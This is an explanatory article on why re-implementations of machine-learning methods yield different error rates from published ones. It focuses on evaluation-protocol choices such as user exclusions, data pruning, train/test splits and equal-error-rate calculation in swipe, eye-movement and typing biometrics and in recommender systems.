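# Why re-implemented machine-learning results differ from published ones: the part played by the evaluation protocol

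## How a published error rate is produced, and what it means to re-implement it

In machine learning, a program called a model works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. To support a new method, researchers usually train a model on some data, test it on other data, and publish its error rate, which is the share of answers it got wrong. Other people use that number to decide which method to build on.

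Someone who rebuilds a method from its published description will often measure a different error rate, usually a worse one. Sometimes the rebuilt program has a mistake in it, but the rates can differ even when the program is correct. An error rate also depends on whose data the researchers kept, which part they held back for testing, how they turned the model's output into a yes or a no, and how they averaged over people. These choices make up the *evaluation protocol*, which is every choice, other than the method itself, that turns a dataset and a model into a reported number.

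Some of the clearest evidence comes from behavioural biometrics, because researchers there have measured the effects of several protocol choices one at a time. Behavioural biometrics is the recognition of people by how they type, swipe or move their eyes.

### Rerunning, re-implementing and starting again with new data

People use "reproduce" for at least three activities. They may rerun the authors' own code or trained model. They may re-implement the method, which means writing new code from its description and, usually, testing it on the same data. Or they may repeat the whole study on new data, with new people.

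A rerun takes the least effort of these and shows the least. If it gives the published number, then the code does produce that number, but the number may still be wrong. If the original code accidentally trains on some of the test data, a rerun will repeat the mistake. A rerun also doesn't check whether the paper accurately describes what the code does.

Re-implementation tests whether a paper describes its method well enough for others to reproduce the result. If a second team writes its own program from the paper and gets the same number, the result probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the first team's code. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, argues that a paper should pass this test before anyone calls it scientifically complete. If the two numbers differ, the difference alone doesn't show why.

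Repeating a study with new data tests whether its finding holds more widely. A swipe recogniser that works for forty students in one laboratory may work badly for older people, and rerunning it on the students' data would not reveal this. Different people should produce somewhat different numbers, so disagreement with the published result is harder to interpret, but agreement is stronger evidence for the finding. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2023) cites an argument by Drummond that a reproduction has more power the further it departs from the original study.

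The standard terms for repeating a study have no agreed definitions. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, compared six sets of definitions and found them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, calls a result "reproduced" when another team uses some of the original team's materials and "replicated" when it uses none, but it used to define the two words the other way round. Other writers distinguish them by whether the code and data are the same. "Rerun" and "re-implementation" are plainer words that describe what somebody did.

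A second team's options depend on whether the first team shared code, data, both or neither along with the text. If the first team shared data but no code, the second team has to re-implement the method. This is still common, and according to *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying machine-learning results, the share of top-conference papers with accessible code has recently fallen.

Gundersen and colleagues distinguish three standards for how closely a re-implementation must match the original, using the example of a study that compares two neural networks for reading handwritten digits. Under the strictest standard, a rebuilt network must give every test image the same label as the original did. Under a looser one, the labels may differ, but the same analysis must still show that the same network is better. Under the loosest, the second team may analyse the results in its own way, and only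 the conclusion must be the same. The strictest test is rarely possible, because only 4% of AI studies publish the raw outputs it needs. Under either of the looser standards, a re-implementation can confirm that one method beats another while measuring quite different error rates for both.

### One measurement from start to finish

A phone that recognises its owner by the way they swipe could lock itself when a stranger picks it up, without asking for a code. Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues built and tested such a system at Oxford, and *FETA* (2022) shows how many decisions go into turning recorded swipes into a published error rate.

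They recruited 470 iPhone users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay, and invited them to take part for either 7 or 31 days. They also brought 45 people into a laboratory to use three Android phones. Each day the iPhone users scrolled through a mock social-media feed to find a post that fitted a description, and swiped through a picture gallery counting, say, the dogs. One continuous sitting is a *session*. People skipped days and dropped out, so the average user completed 13 sessions. In total, the researchers collected 1,166,092 swipes.

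To keep taps out of the data, they then removed any stroke with fewer than three recorded points and any that never moved more than five pixels from where it started. A second team has to apply the same exclusions, and a study from psychology gives a sense of how hard that is. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams re-did the analyses in 64 journal articles. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the original final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The difficult part was rebuilding the cleaning and exclusions that came before the analysis.

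Georgiev and colleagues computed a set of features from each remaining swipe, which are numbers that describe its shape and movement. In their standard set-up, they trained each user's model on that user's earlier swipes and tested it on the later ones. Training also requires swipes from people other than the model's owner, so for each owner they split all the other users at random into two equal halves. One half supplied the "somebody else" examples for training, and the other half, whose swipes were not used to train that model, served as impostors in the test.

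Next they trained a separate model for each user. Their main choice was a support vector machine, a standard technique that finds the boundary that best separates two classes, here "owner" and "not owner". The trained model gives each test swipe a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the owner made the swipe. A designer may average the scores of several consecutive swipes before deciding whether the owner made them, and the number of swipes averaged is the *decision window*. The standard set-up used a decision window of one swipe.

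The last steps turn the scores into a single error rate. For each user, the researchers found the cut-off score at which the two possible kinds of error were equally common and took the error rate at that point. They then averaged these rates over all users.

Very little of this is what a paper's title would call "the method". Another team could keep the same features and the same support vector machine and change every other step. Swipe studies vary widely in these steps. Georgiev and colleagues reviewed 30 earlier studies, each with its own dataset. The median number of users was 40, and the reported error rates ranged from 0% to 22.1%. Nobody can tell from those figures alone which study had the better method.

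### From scores to an equal error rate

A *genuine sample* comes from the person the system is meant to accept, and an *impostor sample* comes from anyone else. The *threshold* is the score above which the system accepts a sample. The *false accept rate* is the share of impostor samples that the system accepts, and the *false reject rate* is the share of genuine samples that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false accept rate but raises the false reject rate.

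Here are twelve invented scores for swipes on one user's phone. The six genuine swipes score 0.95, 0.90, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66 and 0.41. The six impostor swipes score 0.72, 0.52, 0.38, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.10. The two groups overlap, so no threshold classifies all twelve swipes correctly.

| Threshold | Impostor swipes accepted | False accept rate | Genuine swipes rejected | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
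| 0.40 | 2 of 6 | 33.3% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 2 of 6 | 33.3% | 1 of 6 | 16.7% |
| 0.60 | 1 of 6 | 16.7% | 1 of 6 | 16.7% |
| 0.70 | 1 of 6 | 16.7% | 2 of 6 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 | 0 of 6 | 0% | 2 of 6 | 33.3% |

The two rates are equal at a threshold of 0.60, where both are 16.7%. This value is the *equal error rate* (EER), and lower is better. Plotting one error rate against the other for every possible threshold gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, and the EER is one point on it. Some authors plot the share of genuine samples accepted instead of the share rejected, which flips the curve but leaves the information in it unchanged. Two systems with the same EER can perform differently elsewhere on the curve, which matters to a bank that wants almost no false accepts and will tolerate rejecting some genuine customers.

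Even this small calculation can be done in more than one way. Suppose the recording of the 0.95 swipe had failed, leaving five genuine samples. At a threshold of 0.60, the false reject rate would now be one in five, or 20%, against a false accept rate of 16.7%, and no threshold would make the two equal. One program might report their average, 18.3%, while another might draw a line between neighbouring points on the curve and read off where the two rates are equal. The difference between the methods is negligible with thousands of samples, but not with a handful per user.

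Another question is whether the missing swipe should count as an error. *Description of Metrics For the Evaluation of Biometric Performance* (Poh, Chan and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two pairs of terms that researchers often use interchangeably. False match and false non-match rates cover only the comparisons the system managed to make, while false accept and false reject rates describe the whole system, including samples it failed to record or compare. A team that drops unreadable swipes and then reports a "false reject rate" has therefore reported a false non-match rate.

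Poh and colleagues also point out that the EER depends on how the threshold is chosen. The usual calculation sets the threshold from the test scores, which a system in everyday use, such as a phone, does not have. Another method sets the threshold on development data and then counts errors on separate test data. This is closer to real use, but the development data then contribute nothing to the final estimate.

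These steps produce a *per-user EER*, a single number for each user's model. If a study's ten users have EERs of 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 18 and 40%, the paper will probably report one figure for all ten. Georgiev and colleagues would report the mean, but a team that chose the median would report a different figure from the same list.

### Where a gap can come from

The steps above fit into one line:

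reported number = f(method, data, protocol, chance)

For the swipe phone, the method is the set of features and the kind of model. The data are the recorded swipes, including whatever is particular to the people and phones that produced them. The protocol is the discarding, dividing, thresholding and averaging. Chance enters when a program draws random numbers, for instance to choose which half of the other users will play the impostors. A re-implementation has its own version of all four, and a difference in any of them can change the result. So can a bug, which could equally be in the original code or the new code. Differences can also cancel out, so even identical results don't prove that two teams did the same thing.

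Chance can greatly affect a model's test accuracy. In an extreme case cited by Gundersen and colleagues, Pham and colleagues ran the same training 16 times on one model and got test accuracies between 9% and 99%. Neural networks routinely start from random settings and see their training examples in random order, so a single lucky run can make a method look better than it is. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes a run repeatable, but its result may still be unusually good or bad.

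The protocol's effects are also large enough to matter. When Georgiev and colleagues changed several evaluation choices together on the swipe data, using a combination common in the field, the mean EER moved by 8.9 percentage points, a large part of the range of results in the literature they reviewed.

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence about which differences do the most harm to a reproduction. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, they tried to reproduce 22 highly cited studies and logged every problem they met. The most common problem, a vague description of how the method or experiment was implemented, came up 12 times but did little to predict failure. The strongest predictors were a dataset whose online version didn't match the one in the article (five cases) and a missing explanation of how the data were divided into training, validation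 and test sets (four cases). This ranking is only suggestive, because the statistical model included twenty kinds of problem and only 22 studies. It is plausible, though, because a competent programmer can often work out a vaguely described algorithm but can't work out which recordings were in an unspecified test set.

### How common gaps are

The most detailed count of mismatched numbers comes from research on language processing. Belz and colleagues gathered 34 pairs of papers, each an original and an attempt to reproduce it under conditions as similar as possible, and extracted 549 pairs of scores. In 36 cases the second team got no score, for example because the code didn't work or the computing resources ran out. Of the remaining 513 pairs, only 77 matched exactly. That is 15.0%, though the paper reports 14.03% because it divides by all 549.

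Of the 436 scores that differed, 258 were worse than the original and 178 were better. The 59.2% "worse" figure that people quote from this review is a share of those 436. Of all 513 comparable pairs, about half came out worse. *From Guidelines to Practice* (Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel, 2026), a study of reproducibility in computational social science, repeats the 59.2% as if it covered every attempt.

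About three fifths of the differences exceeded 1% of the original score, and about a quarter exceeded 5%. The tendency towards worse results is more interesting than the size of the differences, because chance alone should raise scores as often as it lowers them. Belz and colleagues say the reason is unclear where conditions were meant to be the same. But selection would produce this pattern, because if researchers try several versions and publish the best, an honest repeat will tend to score worse.

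Having the code helps, but it does not guarantee the published scores. In a study the review covers, Wieling and colleagues chose ten papers with available code and data and gave a master's student up to eight hours on each. Of 120 scores, 60 matched exactly, 34 differed, and 26 could not be obtained because the run failed. Researchers also disagree on what counts as a failed reproduction. When four teams separately reproduced the same system for grading language learners' essays, all four found similarly large deviations from the published scores, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed.

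Raff's result looks much better because Raff counted something else. Raff tried to re-implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%. A paper passed if at least 75% of its claims held up. Where a paper compared algorithms, their ranking mattered more than their scores. Raff used the numbers only as a last resort, and accepted anything within 10% of the published value. A paper could therefore pass and still show the kind of gap that Belz and colleagues recorded. Raff also chose the papers by personal interest, so the 63.5% isn't an estimate for the field. The year of publication made no detectable difference to success, which counts against the idea that the problem is new.

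Human researchers had less success in a later study. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues started with 30 highly cited studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get. They fully or partly reproduced half of the remaining 22. The success rate was 86% where the original authors had shared both code and data, and 33% where they had shared only data and the code had to be rewritten. The time limit explains some of that difference. The researchers allowed 40 hours per study and ran out of time on more than half of the attempts, and writing a method from scratch takes longer than running existing code.

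AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now make many such attempts, and their results fall in the same order. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents. The highest success rate was 41% on papers that came with code, data and a trained model, 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15%, reached by a different agent, where it had to write the code. These rates reflect the agents' limits as well as the papers'.

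## Which users, recordings and devices are counted

The ten invented users in the swipe example had a mean per-user EER of 8.0%. If the researchers leave out the two worst users, at 18% and 40%, the mean falls to 2.75%, even though the method and its performance on the other eight haven't changed. A second team that keeps all ten will measure an error rate almost three times as high and may well conclude that its code has a bug.

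Many of the ordinary reasons for losing a user are connected with how hard that user is to recognise, so the effect can be much the same as deleting people for having high error rates, which few researchers would do.

### How people leave a study before anyone scores them

Mansfield and Wayman (2002) warn in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* that a group of volunteers may contain too few people with unusual features, regular jobs or physical disabilities. People who most dislike a technology are also unlikely to volunteer to test it.

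Some participants drop out during a study. GazeBase, a collection of eye-movement recordings, began with 322 college-aged people, but only 14 took part in all nine rounds over 37 months. *Eye Know You* (Lohr, Griffith and Komogortsev, 2022) compared people's first recordings with their later ones. The equal error rate (EER) was 22.8% in the seventh round (35 people), 21.6% in the eighth (31 people) and 20.2% in the ninth (14 people). Recognition normally gets harder as the first recording ages, so the EER should have risen. *Eye Know You* suggests that the shrinking group may partly explain why it fell.

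Participants who stay in a study may still provide too little data. A study needs separate samples for training and testing, so it has to set a minimum per participant. When Georgiev and colleagues compared ways of dividing swipes between sessions, they could use only 409 of the 470 remote users, those who had completed at least two sessions.

Users may also be excluded because their behaviour is inconsistent. Some systems take several samples when a new user registers (*enrolment*) and reject the user if the samples differ too much. Researchers can do the same by hand, as some did in early keystroke studies. In both cases, the excluded users are likely to be those who would have been hardest to recognise.

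Poor recordings can have the same effect if the person causes the problem, for example by wearing glasses that interfere with an eye tracker. Mansfield and Wayman describe an extreme case, in which commercial software saves an enrolled user's sample only if it matches that user's stored record. False rejections are then missing from the data, and the researcher can count them only by writing them down by hand.

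In *Swipe Dynamics as a Means of Authentication* (Lamb, Millar and Fuentes, 2020), office volunteers logged in to a fictional bank by swiping a box off a phone's screen. In each of 38 sessions, one volunteer played the victim and swiped 20 or 40 times. Two others, one of whom had watched the victim swipe, then tried to pass as the victim. The researchers trained each model on the victim's first ten swipes. Six of the 38 victims failed to enrol because they had too few swipes left after the researchers rejected some for poor quality, so the published error rates cover only the other 32.

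The quality check excluded six of the 38 people (16%). The best mean EER against attackers who had not watched the user was 4.54%, but the false reject rate rises to about 20% if the six excluded people count as always rejected. That is probably too harsh, since a real bank would ask for a few more swipes before turning a customer away. But a second team with a more lenient quality check would have kept some of the six, and could have got a different EER from the same recordings.

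### An eye-movement method that did worse the second time

Screening may also have contributed to a much larger gap. Friedman, Nixon and Komogortsev (2017), in *Method to assess the temporal persistence of potential biometric features*, recorded people's eyes as they read a poem. They extracted more than a thousand features from each recording and tested whether keeping only the most stable ones made people easier to recognise. They recorded 298 people twice, about 19 minutes apart, and 68 again after about 11 months.

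Lohr and colleagues re-implemented this method under the name STAR, as a baseline for their own new method. STAR did far worse than the original.

| Time between recordings | Published EER | Re-implemented EER |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 minutes | 2.0% | 15.6% |
| About a year | 10.2% | 24.6% |

The second team knew the method well, as Komogortsev co-wrote both papers. Both papers also use recordings from the same collection. The team still lists three groups of differences that could have caused the gap.

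The original study excluded people with "low recording quality" or "excessively noisy recordings" and discarded the signal recorded after a person finished reading, but the re-implementation did neither. The re-implementation also tested up to 59 people, while the original tested 149 over the short interval and 34 over the long one.

The team also simplified several statistical steps and selected features by their mean EER, whereas the original study had selected them by how often the right person was the best match. The team no longer had access to several features describing the mechanics of the eye, some of which the original study had found highly reliable.

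Nobody tested these differences one at a time, so the 14 percentage points can't be divided among them. Screening is a plausible but unproven cause of the gap, and it could matter a good deal. Of the roughly 870 recordings in the reading test, 23 had no signal in the first ten seconds. For their own new model, Lohr and colleagues replaced missing values with zeros, so two blank openings from different people would have given it identical inputs. This would have hurt STAR less, because STAR used the whole recording. There are also signs that the re-implementation was unstable. The team trained four versions of STAR on different parts of the data, and their EERs at one year had a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

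The number of recordings per person also matters. Lohr and colleagues re-implemented a neural network called DeepEyedentificationLive, whose developers had reported an EER of 5% with 25 people. The developers had enrolled each person from nine trials spread over at least three weeks, but Lohr and colleagues had one enrolment recording per person. Their version of the full network had an EER of 43%, close to guessing, although one of its two halves reached 15.6% on its own. Because the result was so poor, a failure in training the combined network seems a more likely main cause than the choice of recordings.

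### How many people are in the pool

To separate effects like these, researchers have to change one choice while holding the others fixed, as Georgiev and colleagues designed their swipe study to do. The remote users among its 515 participants owned nine models of iPhone, and 68 of them completed all 31 daily sessions. The team also checked 30 earlier swipe studies for six evaluation problems, including small samples and unshared code, and found at least one in every study.

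The standard set-up gave a mean equal error rate (EER) of 8.4%. To measure the effect of sample size, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of users at each of several sizes and repeated the whole evaluation on every group. The mean EER was 9.14% with 40 users (the median number in earlier studies) and 8.41% with 400.

The improvement comes from the training data. Half of the other users supply the "somebody else" swipes, so an owner in a group of 40 has swipes from about 20 other people and an owner in a group of 400 has swipes from about 200. The number of these swipes doesn't depend on the size of the group, because the researchers always matched it to the number of the owner's own swipes. But the swipes are more varied in a larger group, which helps the model learn a better boundary. The improvement was 0.28 percentage points for a random forest, which combines many decision trees,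 and 1.25 for a nearest-neighbour model, which compares each swipe with the most similar training swipes.

Among the 68 users who finished every session, the EER showed no clear trend as the researchers added more of their sessions, and later sessions were no easier to recognise than earlier ones. These were the most persistent users, though, and might not be typical.

A small group also makes the result less certain. In the standard set-up, the per-user EERs had a standard deviation of 5.57 points, so the mean of 40 users has a standard error of about 0.9 points (5.57/√40). Two teams using the same method could easily get results a point or two apart just because they recruited different groups of 40 users. That difference is larger than the average improvement from using 400 users instead of 40.

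A study may find no errors by luck. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in N independent attempts is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. Mansfield and Wayman call this the "Rule of 3". If forty people make one attempt each without an error, the test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 7.5%. More attempts by the same forty people add less information than attempts by new people, because one person's attempts tend to be similar, so their guide recommends recruiting as many people as practicable before collecting more samples from each.

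### Phones that help to identify their owners

The use of nine iPhone models affected the results more than the number of users did. For each phone model, Georgiev and colleagues trained and tested on only that phone's users. They then repeated the evaluation with a group of the same size drawn from all nine phone models, so that group size could not explain the result.

| iPhone model | Users | Mean EER, one phone model | Mean EER, mixed phones | Difference in points |
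|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6s | 70 | 12.3% | 8.8% | 3.5 |
| 6s Plus | 19 | 14.2% | 9.9% | 4.3 |
| 7 | 73 | 11.8% | 8.7% | 3.1 |
| 7 Plus | 50 | 11.6% | 9.1% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 68 | 12.4% | 8.8% | 3.6 |
| 8 Plus | 55 | 12.7% | 9.0% | 3.7 |
| X | 71 | 13.1% | 8.8% | 4.3 |
| XS | 34 | 13.6% | 9.1% | 4.5 |
| XS Max | 30 | 12.9% | 9.3% | 3.6 |

Mixing phones lowered the EER in all nine comparisons, by 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 3.2 to 5.8. Six of the differences were statistically significant. The exceptions were the 6s Plus, the 7 Plus and the XS Max, two of which had the fewest users.

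Swipes carry traces of the phone they were made on, because phones differ in shape, in how people hold them and in how their screens measure touch. Georgiev and colleagues trained a separate model to identify which iPhone a swipe came from, and tested it on people not in its training data. It was right 44% of the time, against 11% for guessing. Even among the iPhone 6s, 7 and 8, whose screens have the same size and resolution, it was right 49% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

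In the mixed group, only about one in eight of the other users had the same iPhone model as a given owner. An authentication model could therefore reject many impostors by detecting differences between phones, which would not help against a thief using the owner's phone. The lower EER overstates how well the model would protect a stolen phone, although it may be suitable for a service that checks remote logins, where an attacker can use another device. Mixing phones across a dataset is also harmless if each attacker uses the victim's phone, as seems to have happened in the sessions that Lamb and colleagues ran.

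Error rates can also differ between phones when the users are the same. In the laboratory, 45 people each used two Android phones with equal resolution, and the mean EER was 14.4% on the OnePlus 5 and 17.3% on the Blu Vivo 6. Georgiev and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the devices, though people may also have swiped differently in the two sessions. A team that repeats a swipe study on other phones can expect a gap of this size even if it copies everything else.

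The EER also depends on which swipes a team counts. The standard result of 8.4% is for left swipes only, which were the most common kind. The mean EER was 10.1% for upward scrolls, 16.2% for right swipes and 19.0% for downward scrolls. Right swipes and downward scrolls were rare in the app, so their models had fewer training examples. This range is wider than in any of the phone comparisons. If a paper reports one EER for "swipes", it could be for any of these kinds or some blend of them.

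### Recommender systems and their missing newcomers

Recommender systems predict what people will like from what they and others have chosen before. They do badly with new users, who have made few choices. Researchers often remove such users from the data before testing, a practice called *pruning*.

MovieLens, a research website where people rate films, has supplied the field's most popular dataset. Most versions of the dataset include only users who rated at least 20 films. Joseph Konstan, one of the founders of MovieLens, said this was because researchers need enough ratings per user to divide between training and testing, and because a user's first ratings partly reflect which films the site showed to newcomers.

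Beel and Brunel (2019), in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, used the one unpruned version to study the users whom the rule removes, those with fewer than 20 ratings. These users made up 42% of a sample of 70,807 people but supplied only 5% of the ratings. The researchers ran six algorithms and measured the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical difference in stars between a predicted and an actual rating. This error averaged 1.03 for the removed users and 0.84 for the rest. For everyone together it was 0.86, so pruning made the algorithms look about 2% better.

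That effect is small because the calculation averages over ratings, and the missing users made few of them. Weighting the two groups by number of users instead gives an overall error of about 0.92, so pruning would appear to cut the error by about 9%.

Pruning didn't change which of the six algorithms performed best. Beel and Brunel thought that heavier pruning or a more varied set of algorithms might change the winner. Winter (2025) tested this in *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, a bachelor's thesis that Beel supervised. Winter ran eleven algorithms on five datasets, with minimums of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 interactions per user. A minimum of 20 left only 1.86% of the users in data from Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses.

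With the same minimum of 20, Winter kept 15% of MovieLens users, whereas Beel and Brunel kept 58%. This is probably because Winter first cut each dataset to a random subset of fixed size, which would leave many users with shorter histories. Two papers can therefore report the same minimum but test on quite different groups of users.

Winter scored the algorithms by how well they placed relevant items near the top of a list of ten. When both the training and the test data had a minimum of 100 interactions, the average score of one older algorithm was 96% higher than on the unpruned data. Some newer algorithms scored lower, one by 80%. The top-scoring algorithm could also change with the minimum. On MovieLens, a method that matches similar items came first at minimums of 5, 10 and 20, recommending the most popular items came first at 50, and a neural network came first at 100.

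When Winter trained on pruned data but tested on all users, most of the older algorithms' advantage disappeared, and every algorithm did worse as pruning increased. An algorithm that matches users with similar tastes had usually ranked first when tested on pruned data, but it ranked sixth or lower in 12 of 25 cases when tested on all users. Part of this fall comes from the test itself, because a model has little information about users left out of its training data. The results still show that a ranking measured on active users does not necessarily hold for all users.

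Few readers could detect the problem from the papers alone. Beel and Brunel estimated that 48% of the 88 conference papers they checked relied at least partly on pruned data. A later review cited by Winter found that 44% of studies did not report how they prepared their data.

### When leaving people out is legitimate

Excluding users from a study is defensible if a phone would refuse the same people at enrolment and ask them to use a PIN instead. The study then correctly measures what the remaining users would experience, as long as it also reports how many people the phone refused. For the ten invented users, reporting "2.75%, with one user in five refused" could be as honest as reporting "8.0%, with nobody refused".

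This only works if the phone could identify those two users at enrolment. Researchers who pick them out afterwards because of their high error rates are using information the phone would not have. Mansfield and Wayman say that testers should exclude data only for reasons fixed in advance and independent of the comparison scores. Testers may discard a sample from the wrong finger, for example, but should keep a record of it. In a laboratory test, they should not discard an enrolment just because it is an outlier. They may run trial matches during enrolment, since a real system could do so too, but must leave those scores out of the results.

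The guide also asks for two refusal rates. The *failure-to-enrol rate* is the share of people for whom the system can't create a usable record. Testers should decide beforehand how many attempts each person gets, and must report the percentage who fail. The *failure-to-acquire rate* is the share of later attempts in which the system can't get a good enough sample. Stricter quality control raises this rate but lowers the matching errors. For a system that makes a single comparison with one stored record, the guide's formula for the false reject rate reduces to:

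false reject rate = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

Here FTA is the failure-to-acquire rate and FNMR is the false non-match rate, the share of genuine comparisons that the system gets wrong. Suppose a system accepts every recording and has a false non-match rate of 5%, so its false reject rate is also 5%. If a stricter check discards 10% of recordings and lowers the false non-match rate to 2%, the false reject rate becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 11.8%. A paper that reported only the 2% would present this as an improvement, although genuine users would fail more than twice as often.

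By this standard, Lamb and colleagues did the most important thing, which was to report how many people failed to enrol and why. Keeping every recording, as Lohr and colleagues did, avoids overstating the method's performance but can understate it, because an eye tracker in everyday use could detect that it had recorded nothing for ten seconds and prompt the user to try again.

The defence is much weaker for recommender systems, because a film site can't refuse to serve new users. Beel and Brunel advise individual researchers not to prune at all, and ask anyone who thinks a method suits a particular group to report results for both that group and the full dataset. When computing power is limited, Beel suggests training on the pruned data but testing on the unpruned data as a compromise.

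## How data are divided between training and testing

Two teams that keep the same users and recordings can still get very different error rates if they divide the recordings differently between training and testing. Researchers test a model on samples left out of training, because a model can score perfectly on its training data by memorising it. But a sample left out of training can still be almost a copy of one that was included.

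### Why some samples resemble each other

Someone swiping through a photo gallery for two minutes probably holds the phone in the same hand and stays in the same chair, so consecutive swipes will look a lot alike. The next day they may be standing on a train, and their swipes will look somewhat different. Another person's swipes will usually differ more.

Samples from motion sensors can be even more alike. A program normally cuts the sensor's signal into short stretches called windows and treats each as one sample, and the windows often overlap. If a window lasts five seconds and a new one starts every 0.2 seconds, neighbouring windows share 4.8 seconds of recording.

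A *random split* assigns samples to training or testing by chance, regardless of person or session, so many test samples are nearly identical to a training sample. The model can get these right from the resemblance alone, but swipes made on a later day will have no such close match in the training data. This is a form of *leakage*, in which training includes information that would not be available when the model is in use.

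### Dividing one person's swipes

Georgiev and colleagues measured how much the division between training and testing data matters for swipes. They divided each owner's swipes in five ways, using the 409 remote users with at least two sessions and keeping the rest of their standard set-up fixed.

| Division of the owner's swipes | Mean EER | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One session only, first half for training and second half for testing | 5.6% | ±0.25 points |
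| All sessions mixed, swipes picked at random | 6.4% | ±0.28 points |
| All swipes in time order, earlier ones for training | 8.6% | ±0.55 points |
| Whole sessions in time order, earlier ones for training | 10.1% | ±0.70 points |
| Whole sessions picked at random | 10.2% | ±0.68 points |

The highest of these error rates is nearly twice the lowest, although the people and the method are the same. Testing within one session gave the lowest EER even though the model trained on only half a session, so people must swipe quite consistently within a session. The random split gave an EER almost as low, because nearly every session supplied both training and test swipes.

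The time-order split usually cuts partway through a session, so parts of that session appear in both the training and test data. For a user with only two or three sessions, the part in the test data can be a large share of the test. A *session-wise split* keeps each session whole, and it raised the EER by another 1.5 points.

Random splits seem to distort results mainly by putting swipes from the same session in both the training and test sets. Georgiev and colleagues object to these splits because they test the model on swipes older than some of its training data, which never happens on a real phone. But picking whole sessions at random also tests the model on older swipes, and in their study it gave almost the same EER as taking sessions in order. Order could still matter more over longer periods than the month their study covered, since Friedman and colleagues found eye movements much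 harder to recognise after a year than after twenty minutes.

A phone that learns its owner's swipes this week has to recognise them next week, so 10.1% is the most realistic of these figures. The rest of the swipe study used the time-order split as standard because it was the most common choice in earlier work, so its 8.4% is also a little too low. Switching from the time-order split to a random one lowered the EER by a similar amount, 2.1 to 2.6 points, for all four kinds of model that the researchers tried.

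In a review of 30 earlier swipe studies, 18% split the data at random and another 30% didn't explain clearly how they split it. Guessing the split wrongly could change a re-implementer's result by almost four points.

The gap also appears in typing data. Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, used a dataset in which people typed in two sessions. Training on the first session and testing on the second gave an accuracy of 86.41%. Adding typing from the second session to the training data raised accuracy to 95.03%. They attribute the difference to gradual changes in how people type, but any other difference between the sessions could have the same effect. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because they don't name the model behind these two figures and their other results on the same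 dataset, with the sessions kept apart, range from 30% to 53%.

Keeping sessions apart doesn't remove every clue of this kind. In another experiment, Dibya and colleagues used a collection in which 133 people typed the same password over 110 days. They trained the model on each person's first 25% of sessions, tuned it on the next 15%, and tested it on the last 60%. The most useful of the model's 231 features was the day of the week. The researchers suggest that people type differently when they are tired on a Monday. A simpler explanation is that volunteers tended to come in on their own regular days, so the weekday helped identify them. If so, the test overstates how well the model would protect an account, because a thief can type a stolen password on any day.

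### Models meant for new people

A phone only has to recognise an owner who has already enrolled. Many other models, such as one that checks a patient's walk for signs of Parkinson's disease, have to work for people who were not in the training data. For these models, any resemblance between a person's training and test samples can cause leakage, even if the samples come from different sessions.

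Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the problem with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. Two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease in this group, and a model diagnosing each person from the other three will be right about half the time. If a random split instead puts nine of each person's ten recordings in training, the model can get every test recording right by recognising the four people from their speeds, without learning anything about Parkinson's disease. For example, it can learn that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second is healthy.

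A *person-wise split* prevents this by putting all of a person's samples in either the training set or the test set. Researchers with little data often combine it with *cross-validation*. They divide the data into, for example, ten parts called folds, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each fold has served as the test set. The person-wise version keeps each person's samples in a single fold, whereas ordinary cross-validation assigns samples to folds at random. If every fold contains just one person, the method is usually called leave-one-subject-out.

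Saeb and colleagues compared random folds with person-wise folds on real recordings from 30 people who carried a smartphone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked, and climbed up and down stairs. The model had to identify the activity from 2.56 seconds of movement. With random folds, its error rate was about 2%, even with data from only two of the 30 people. With person-wise folds, the error rate was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with all 30. Data from more people should make it easier to recognise a stranger's movements, but only the person-wise test showed this improvement.

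The effect also depends on the kind of model. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) tested four models on data from 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises. Two of the models, a nearest-neighbour model and a decision tree, are good at memorising individual samples. Switching from random to person-wise folds cut their F1 scores (equivalent to accuracy in this set-up) by about 10% on average, and by 16% when the windows overlapped. The other two models reduce each activity to a few summary numbers, and their scores hardly changed. A random split can therefore make one method look better than another just because it is better at memorising samples.

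Splitting the data into random folds can also make a useless step look useful. Overlapping the windows raised the scores of the nearest-neighbour model and the decision tree by about 10% with random folds, but did not improve them with person-wise folds.

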